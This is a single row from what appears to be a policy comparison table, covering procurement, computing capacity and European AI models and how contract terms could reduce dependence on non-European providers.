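| Procurement, computing capacity and European models | Little, except for European developers | Could reduce dependence on them | Through contract terms | No |
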